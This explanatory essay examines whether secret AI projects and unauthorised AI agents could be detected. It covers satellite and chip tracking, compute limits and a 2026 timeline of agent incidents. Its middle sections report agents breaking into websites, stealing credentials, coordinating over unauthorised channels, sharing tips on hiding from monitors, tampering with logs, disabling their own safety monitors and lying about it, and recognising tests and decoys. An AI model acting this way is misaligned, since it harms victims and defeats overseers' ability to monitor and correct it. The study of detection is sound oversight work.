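A large project leaves several signs. It needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. The chips need buildings, cooling equipment and about as much electricity as a town uses. The project also needs researchers, and when those researchers stop publishing, their former colleagues may notice.

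### Measuring a data centre from outside

People with no official access already measure large AI sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 its public database covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, drawing 170 megawatts (MW). Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 must have nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

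Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers work. They start with news reports, company announcements and building permits, then look in satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse rarely has all three. The cooling equipment also shows how much power the computers use, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat:

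IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment uses, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Epoch estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit gave almost exactly the same figure. To estimate the number of chips, Epoch divides the IT power by the power used by each chip and its share of the supporting equipment.

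Analysts can check the images against permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centres normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

About 80% of Epoch's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some sites are harder to estimate. Epoch once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

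These results come from sites whose owners mostly weren't hiding them. Even so, Epoch had covered only about 46% of the world's AI computing power by December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in ordinary data centres that Epoch has not yet catalogued, so a hidden site would be one of many missing from its data.

Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing, and Epoch often doesn't know which company is renting a site. A secret project could therefore use a known data centre and pass its work off as ordinary business. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) acknowledges that satellites and other remote methods are poor at detecting violations that involve only software. Inspectors could check what the chips are running, but the owner would have to let them in.

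### How small a site could escape notice

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how detection gets harder as sites shrink. The table shows their estimates for three site sizes.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least this power, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines |
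| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial electricity customers |

Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and its results are the closest thing to a measured detection rate. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that one analysis can't establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public does.

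The 10 MW limit applies to owners who aren't hiding anything. If an owner is hiding a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out one with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using infrared images, inspections and records from the companies that supply data centres, but expect that underwater sites, or hidden ones with strong security, would be hard to find with these methods.

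Monitoring the electricity grid could reveal a large site, unless the site generates its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a government could plausibly power such a site without using the grid, though it would still have to get rid of the heat.

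### Following the chips

Searchers can also count chips where they are made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore count nearly every new advanced AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would remain practical even if an agreement covered very small clusters.

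Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data, report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that much of the remainder could be traced too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have roughly a million chips at most, not many fewer than Colossus 2. But the missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, so a secret project would have to gather them or link distant sites.

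Smuggling shows how badly chip tracking can fail. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The trade was still going on in September 2026, when C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, described routes through universities and Southeast Asia.

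Most of these chips probably went to ordinary commercial users. But if smugglers can get hundreds of thousands of them past US export controls, a government could probably obtain enough for a secret project. Investigators did find some of the smuggled chips, since indictments and press reports alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. US authorities have also put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted, according to a Reuters report summarised by Windows Central.

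### What a ban would have to detect

The most detailed plan for stopping secret projects comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with limits on the number of computing operations used to train a model:

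- The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need.

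The 16-chip rule makes sense given how long 16 chips would take to perform 10²⁴ operations. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years. Ten thousand would take little more than a day.

Satellites could not enforce the rule, because 16 H100s use only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections. They would also restrict research that could make AI more capable without more chips, and enforcing that restriction would depend even more on people willing to share what they know.

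The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a more specific estimate of how many chips would remain hidden. Its Plan A is also an agreement between the United States and China, but it would slow AI development and then pause it for a time instead of stopping it at today's level. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The remaining 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

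According to Epoch, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5% would be about 30,000. These could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's SB 53, in under six weeks. They could train a powerful model, but a secret laboratory would also need chips for experiments and for running its AI researchers. It is therefore reasonable to expect slow progress, though the ten-year figure depends on how much progress comes from computing power and how much from ideas. *Introducing Plan A* presents its 98.5% figure as an estimate, and no government has tried such a search.

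The 98.5% is a share of chips, not the chance of finding a secret project. A search could locate nearly all the chips in a country and still miss the cluster the project was using.

### Better algorithms make smaller sites dangerous

Every limit based on computing power weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose training a model with some ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years. If it falls sixfold a year, it will be about 5 × 10²³ by then, below the limit at which MIRI's agreement bans training.

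The table converts this into the number of H100s needed to finish the run in 100 days, at half their peak speed.

| Years from now | Requirement falls threefold a year | Requirement falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,600 chips | 11,600 chips |
| 1 | 3,900 | 1,900 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 3 | 430 | 54 |

The project starts out just large enough for a satellite to recognise. After one year it is too small at either rate, and after three years at the faster rate it would fit in a shipping container. Better chips shrink it further, since chips' computing per watt has been rising by about 1.6 times a year, according to the figure Scher and Thiergart use.

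Researchers disagree about how fast the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models is falling. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that it had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their 95% range was five to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction each year. The later paper that introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index estimated a reduction closer to sixfold a year.

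Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that such averages overstate the gains for small models. The 2024 estimate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but they could account for less than 100-fold at small scale. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as models get larger. If they are right, a small hidden project would benefit less from better algorithms than the table suggests.

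The table also assumes a fixed level of AI ability. A group that wants to repeat what others achieved three years ago can use a much smaller site, but a group that wants to be first may need more chips every year. Epoch AI calculated in late 2025 that, if trends continued, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Nobody could hide a project that large, although its owner might lie about its purpose. Chip tracking would therefore work best if superintelligence requires a lot of computing power, and would largely fail if somebody finds a way to build it with little.

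### People, and what they stop saying

A sizeable project employs people. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post named after banks' anti-money-laundering checks, proposes linking job advertisements with building permits, imports, electricity demand and water use. An advertisement for data-centre engineers is weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger evidence in a town where someone has just ordered a new substation and satellite images show no new factory that would explain it.

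Scher and Thiergart add spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international officials. These do not depend on the size of the building, so they could reveal projects that satellites miss, but a small project has fewer people who might talk.

Researchers can also give away a secret project when they stop publishing. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme. American physicists had in fact been withholding papers on fission since 1940. Flyorov's letter was not the only warning, because Soviet spies had already reported on British plans for a bomb.

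Flyorov could infer something from the silence because physicists had until recently published nearly everything. AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so one more missing paper would hardly stand out. It would be more suspicious if many specialists in one subject stopped publishing at once, left their jobs and did not appear at any known company, although a new start-up could also explain this.

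### What an alarm would mean

Studies of verification usually rank methods instead of estimating how likely each is to find a secret project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, including a group aimed at secret projects, and ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival country has a secret project, and that a search would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the project existed and 5% of the time if it didn't. In 1,000 such situations, 100 would involve a real project, and 80 of those would set off the alarm. The other 900 would produce 45 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be correct in 80 cases out of 125, or 64%. If the search raised no alarm, the chance of a secret project would fall to about 2%.

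If the initial chance were only 1%, the same alarm would be right about 14% of the time. A government that threatened its rival on that evidence would usually be threatening a country with no secret project. It would do better to check with another method first. A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the 14% to about 72%, provided the two methods' errors were independent. But a cryptocurrency mine, which needs heavy cooling and constant power, could fool both a satellite analyst and someone reading electricity records.

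If better algorithms let the project move to a smaller site, and the chance of detecting it fell from 80% to 20%, finding nothing would lower the probability that a project exists only from 10% to about 9%. The search would cost as much as before but provide almost no reassurance.

### Finding out afterwards

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. Scientists used the dust to estimate when the explosion had happened, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

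The detection worked very well but gave no warning. American officials had known for years that the Soviet Union wanted a bomb, but they misjudged how soon it would have one. In July 1949 the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

A search for a secret AI project could fail in the same way. Analysts might find the buildings, count the chips and identify some of the staff without learning how capable the latest model was. They might not even get physical evidence like the dust, because finishing a training run releases nothing that an aircraft could collect, and the completed model fits on a few disks.

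## Would AI agents acting without permission be noticed?

A finished AI model fits on a few disks, but it leaves traces on other people's computers when it acts on the internet. These traces are the closest thing in AI to the signals SETI listens for. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into websites or posted on them without authorisation, and the dates of these incidents show how long people took to notice.

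### How long it took

The table covers nine cases in which agents reached systems outside the company or laboratory running them. Many of the dates come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which runs to 24 October. Where only the month of the act is public, the interval is a range.

| Case | Act | Discovery | Attribution to an AI agent | Public disclosure | Act to disclosure | Who noticed first |
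|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | By 13 July | By 16 July; to OpenAI, 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | 5 days | Victim |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 10 September | By 10 September | 24 September | 98 days | Apparently the developer |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | 91–120 days | Developer |
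| Three companies (Google) | May | Date not public | By 18 September | 18 September | 110–140 days | Unclear |
| Outside chatbot contacted during training (OpenAI) | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | 5 days at most | Developer |
| German programming wiki (apparently OpenAI) | About two months, under way by June | June | By early September | Early September | At least 2 months | Victim |
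| Canadian national archives (developer unconfirmed) | 28 May and 9 June | By 28 September | By 28 September, tentatively | 28 September | 123 days | Third party |
| Philadelphia police website (Anthropic) | 18 July | By 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October | 83 days | Apparently the developer |
| Epoch AI's website (reportedly a Google model) | 20 October | October | October | 13 November | 24 days | Victim |

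Three of the nine cases became public within a month. In two of them the victim noticed the agents, and in the third OpenAI caught an agent during a training run. The other six cases took at least two months to become public, and the attempts on the Canadian archives took about four.

Some of the long delays ended only when somebody went back through old records. Anthropic found its three intrusions by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The earliest evidence had existed since April, so for most of the delay nobody had looked for it.

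Companies and governments also took time to publish what they knew. Google confirmed its model's intrusions only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, and told the public two weeks later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

A moderator on the German wiki noticed the activity months before the public learned its cause. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to the little-used site, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. According to SiliconANGLE, the moderator found the messages in June and began deleting them. In early September, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, published a report linking the messages to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI disputed that the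 activity was hacking, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several signs of trouble before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three in particular:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software store to exchange messages with other agents. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to.
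- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software store, staff found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

The three signs gave OpenAI about six weeks, two weeks and six days of warning before the break-in began on 11 July. Staff investigated two of them but did not foresee an attack on another company. According to the report, leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. There was also an innocent explanation, as Yudkowsky would expect, because a cybersecurity test is supposed to look like an attack.

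OpenAI finally discovered the break-in at Hugging Face after an alarm about its own systems. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on those systems, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already detected the intrusion and then replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. Evidence from Hugging Face helped OpenAI connect the activity on its own systems to the intrusion.

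### What detection depended on

A victim with good security can notice an agent quickly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the intrusion by using a language model to pick out important security alerts. It noticed the intrusion by 13 July at the latest, when its staff cut off the agents. A Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, puts the detection two days before the attack ended, which would mean about 11 July.

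Even so, the agents had time to steal credentials and copy private code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face did not connect them or give them high enough priority. Its investigators then needed AI to read the logs of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first rejected the requests because the logs contained real attack code, so they used a Chinese model they could run themselves.

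Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model the system used. Identifying the model usually requires the developer's records, which may be incomplete or altered. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel. As part of their efforts to fool the test's scoring system, the agents tried to tamper with logs. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

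Software that monitors agents as they work could raise the alarm earlier. OpenAI has expanded its use of systems that check a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what the agents had done, so the claim is weaker evidence than detecting an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be.

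Agents can also disable the monitors. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases during internal coding work. On 3 October, an agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October, another agent removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI disclosed both cases later that month and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. A developer therefore needs a way to notice when a monitor has stopped reporting.

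Noticing also helps little if nobody follows it up. Anonymous sources told Reuters that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation in the case of the German wiki. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said that claims its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false.

### Setting out to find agents

Some researchers have tried to detect AI agents without waiting for a victim to report an attack. In October 2024, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, put decoy servers online. They looked like poorly protected computers worth attacking and were designed to record anyone who tried to get in.

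Almost all attacks on such servers come from ordinary automated programs. To pick out AI, Palisade hid instructions in the text that the servers sent back, which a simple program would ignore but a language model might follow. Palisade then used the speed of the reply to separate AI from people, who usually take longer to read and type. This method is the nearest equivalent to SETI's narrow-bandwidth test, and it partly solves the filtering problem that Kelly and Eagleman faced in 2011.

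By spring 2025, the servers had recorded more than 11 million attempts to gain access. Palisade identified eight possible AI agents and confirmed two of them. Even if all eight were agents, they would account for only about one in 1.4 million attempts. Agents today are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence about them. It also doesn't show how many agents were acting without permission, since a person may have told both confirmed agents to attack.

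A decoy also works only if agents have a reason to visit it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, so they might have ignored a random server. Epoch AI had much more success in October 2026 by putting a decoy where agents were already searching.

That case began when Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents the impossible task of obtaining official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), about 40 agents began probing Epoch's website on 20 October. Epoch noticed, then set up a decoy and a way for the agents to message its staff. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists the incident report under 13 November.

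Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently. When Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. A capable agent might also recognise a decoy, just as models recognise tests.

Other searchers look for traces that agents have already left. A group of volunteers called Swarmchasers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by 10 September, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds were a handful of posts, and many had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read the posts but usually could not tell who was running the agents.

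Investigators sometimes had better evidence of where the activity came from. According to the Reuters reporters Satter and Seetharaman, investigators traced some of it to internet addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. This narrows the search but does not show that the activity came from OpenAI, because Microsoft has many other customers.

The volunteers' work resembles the search through old recordings that explained blc1, but the volunteers hope to find more examples of the signal rather than more interference. They depend on agents writing recognisable messages in public places, so they would miss an agent that copied data quietly or used a private channel.

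OpenAI plans to add decoys inside its own research systems, where access to them should be easier to interpret. For example, no authorised program has a reason to open a fake password file, so any attempt to open one would be suspicious. But such a decoy would not reveal an agent running on somebody else's computers.

### The cases nobody noticed

The table contains only cases that somebody noticed and made public, so its delays are probably shorter than those for unauthorised activity as a whole. The bias is strongest for recent cases. An incident from October 2026 could appear in the table by late November only if it became public within two months, and one that takes four months to surface can't be added until February. The 24-day delay in the Epoch case is therefore weak evidence that detection has improved.

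Comparing independent searches gives a rough idea of how many cases remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 affected websites and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's sites, so it may have found about half of all the sites. The total would then be about 20. Together the teams have found 16, which would leave about four undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

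The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every site is equally easy to find, but neither seems true here. Satter and Seetharaman report that most investigators identified the same core set of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners, though their total counts differed. This overlap could mean that few sites remain undiscovered, or only that everyone searched the same kinds of site. Agents that left no public trace would be missed however closely the lists agreed.

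These agents were also easier to detect than a superintelligence might be. Most were taking tests or being trained, so their developers had records to search afterwards. Some did not recognise that they had left a test. Willison (2026) quotes a case from OpenAI in which a model attacked a real website because its address matched that of a fictional target. A model that believes it is still in a test has little reason to hide from the website's owner.

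A more capable system might need fewer actions for the same result, or might wait until nobody was watching. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. That may be too pessimistic, since developers are adding monitors and more people are looking. But detecting agents that make thousands of requests or post messages on a public wiki is weak evidence that anyone would detect an agent that did neither.

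## Would a warning leave enough time, and would it be used?

Even if somebody notices a sign of superintelligence at once, people need time to check it, agree on a response and carry it out. The events of 2026 give rough numbers for how long that takes and show what companies and governments did with the warnings they had.

### Lead time against response time

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month. An AI that could complete half of all month-long tasks would not be a superintelligence, but it could take over large parts of AI research, so a response should be in place by then. Getting there from 16 hours takes

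log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

Estimates of the doubling time differ. METR put it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but at 89 days for the period since 2024. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated it at roughly four months. *AI Warnings Demand Public Control* (Teige, 2026) gives METR's latest figure, from 20 November, as about 3.6 months.

Response times vary even more. METR took 11 weeks to assess Anthropic and published the assessment a week later, about three months in total. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work within days or weeks of incidents in 2026, so it is fair to allow one month for a company that wants to stop.

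Laws take much longer. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a state law on AI safety, in July 2026, but the audits it requires don't start until 2028, at least 17 months later. Writing a new law adds time. California's legislators introduced their first major bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in February 2024. The governor vetoed it, and its successor, SB 53, took effect 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

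The table shows how many months would be left after each response. A minus sign means the response would come too late.

| Doubling time | Lead time | After an assessment and a company pause (4 months) | After an assessment and a delay like SB 315's (20 months) | After an assessment and a new law (26 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 20 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 months | 14 months | 10 | −6 | −12 |
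| 3.6 months | 12 months | 8 | −8 | −14 |
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 | −10 | −16 |

Only the company pause comes in time at every rate. A new law is late even at the slowest.

These figures extrapolate a disputed measure. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so Mythos Preview may already have been further along, and nobody knows whether month-long tasks will follow the trend. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time will also shrink. If it started at four months and each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the lead time would be about 12 months instead of 14. Much of the lead time has already passed. The ten months in the bottom row, counted from May 2026, end in March 2027.

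The starting point can matter more than the doubling time. Naam calculates that OpenAI's models can complete research tasks of only about 16 minutes with 80% success. Reaching tasks that take a working month would require about 9.3 doublings, or three years at four months each, which would be long enough for any response in the table.

Official reports add delays. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. By that October its leaders had decided that one report a year was too slow, and they began publishing shorter updates between the annual reports. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, cited a study in which the best systems' time horizon grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. The updates shorten the publishing delay, but governments still have to decide what to do.

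### How fast might the last stretch be?

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project gave one of the shortest timelines. Unless companies deliberately slow down, all its forecasters think a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research from people, will probably arrive in 2027. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that METR's November assessment was the largest single influence on them. Eli Lifland, one of the group, moved his median date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

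If they are right, there is no time to design a response after the next warning. Only laws already in force, governments' existing emergency powers and pauses that companies could begin at once would help.

In February, the same group had moved its forecast in the other direction. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group judged that progress had been running at about two-thirds of the pace in its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, and pushed its forecast for AGI back to between 2029 and 2032. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but a policy that switched on whenever this group's date came within two years would have been off in the spring and on by the end of the year.

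Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was also alarmed. In the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto that November and later published with Wiblin, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about even if developers built AI as fast as they could. He admitted that no model or comparable past event supports any particular number.

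Part of his case is a comparison with mathematics, where AI had produced a burst of new results in October 2026 that he thought surpassed those of the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way, though he acknowledged that it is messier and depends more on computing power. The comparison makes a sudden acceleration plausible, but unlike a proof, a new training method usually has to be tested in a training run.

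In an interview summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano also said that existing methods of risk assessment and governance would probably not detect the danger until it was too late. His view implies that developers should slow down now, before a clearer warning comes.

The slower forecasts are decades later than these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. It used a demanding definition, under which AI had to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute collected the answers in April and May, before the events that alarmed the other forecasters.

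On that timetable, governments could negotiate treaties and train inspectors after a warning. But a warning system would have to go many more years without a false alarm. A 10% chance of a false alarm each year would mean a 92% chance of at least one over 24 years.

Track records don't show which group to believe. Teige cites a 2025 study by the same institute that found no statistically significant link between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and how much long-term danger they expected. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, thinks a plan should work whether or not one arrives that year. That is sensible, because a system designed for 2047 would be no help if such an AI arrived in 2027, while one ready by then can keep running for another 20 years.

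### What people did with the warnings of 2026

Some companies had decided in advance what would count as a warning and how they would respond. The table compares those cases, and one from 2025, with the cases in which a company improvised.

| Warning or commitment | Threshold set beforehand? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons, May 2025 | Yes | Anthropic added the promised protections |
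| GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, August–September 2026 | Yes | OpenAI paused some work, added controls and restricted access |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to help improve AI, November 2026 | Yes | OpenAI classed it as High and released it |
| Pledge to pause without adequate safeguards, February 2026 | Yes | Anthropic removed the pledge |
| Faster AI research at Anthropic, summer 2026 | Yes | Anthropic's public report put it below the threshold; METR disagreed |
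| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No clear one | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
| Agent contacted an outside chatbot, September 2026 | No clear one | OpenAI paused most work on its best models that used tools |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests, September 2026 | No clear one | OpenAI shelved the release |

Anthropic's safety thresholds worked only partly for Claude Opus 4. In 2023, the company promised stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that reached certain dangerous abilities. It applied these protections to Opus 4 after its testers found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. But it had also promised to define the next level by then, with detailed tests for signs that a model was approaching it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy lacked those tests.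 Anthropic replied that it had since replaced the 2023 version, and that its current policy did set ability thresholds for the next level.

GPT-6 Astra provides the best evidence for thresholds. OpenAI's rules use the levels High and Critical for dangerous abilities. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattacks, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, so it is hard to know how much the threshold would have achieved alone.

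The hacking threshold also did not cover some of the testers' concerns. They found that Astra could recognise about half of their tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement in November. People worried about an intelligence explosion most want to monitor this kind of ability. But reaching a threshold slows a company down only if its rules require that, and the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules called for tighter security, not a pause, when a model reached High for self-improvement.

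In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic and METR later disagreed about whether the pace of Anthropic's research had doubled, a dispute over a threshold that the company had kept.

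The quickest responses followed incidents. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had put a two-week pause on part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward. After its models broke into three organisations, Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 25 September, five days after one of its agents contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI was pausing most training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* then said that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

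These pauses show that a company can act much faster than a legislature. They were also short, and the company that paused decided when to resume. OpenAI published the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

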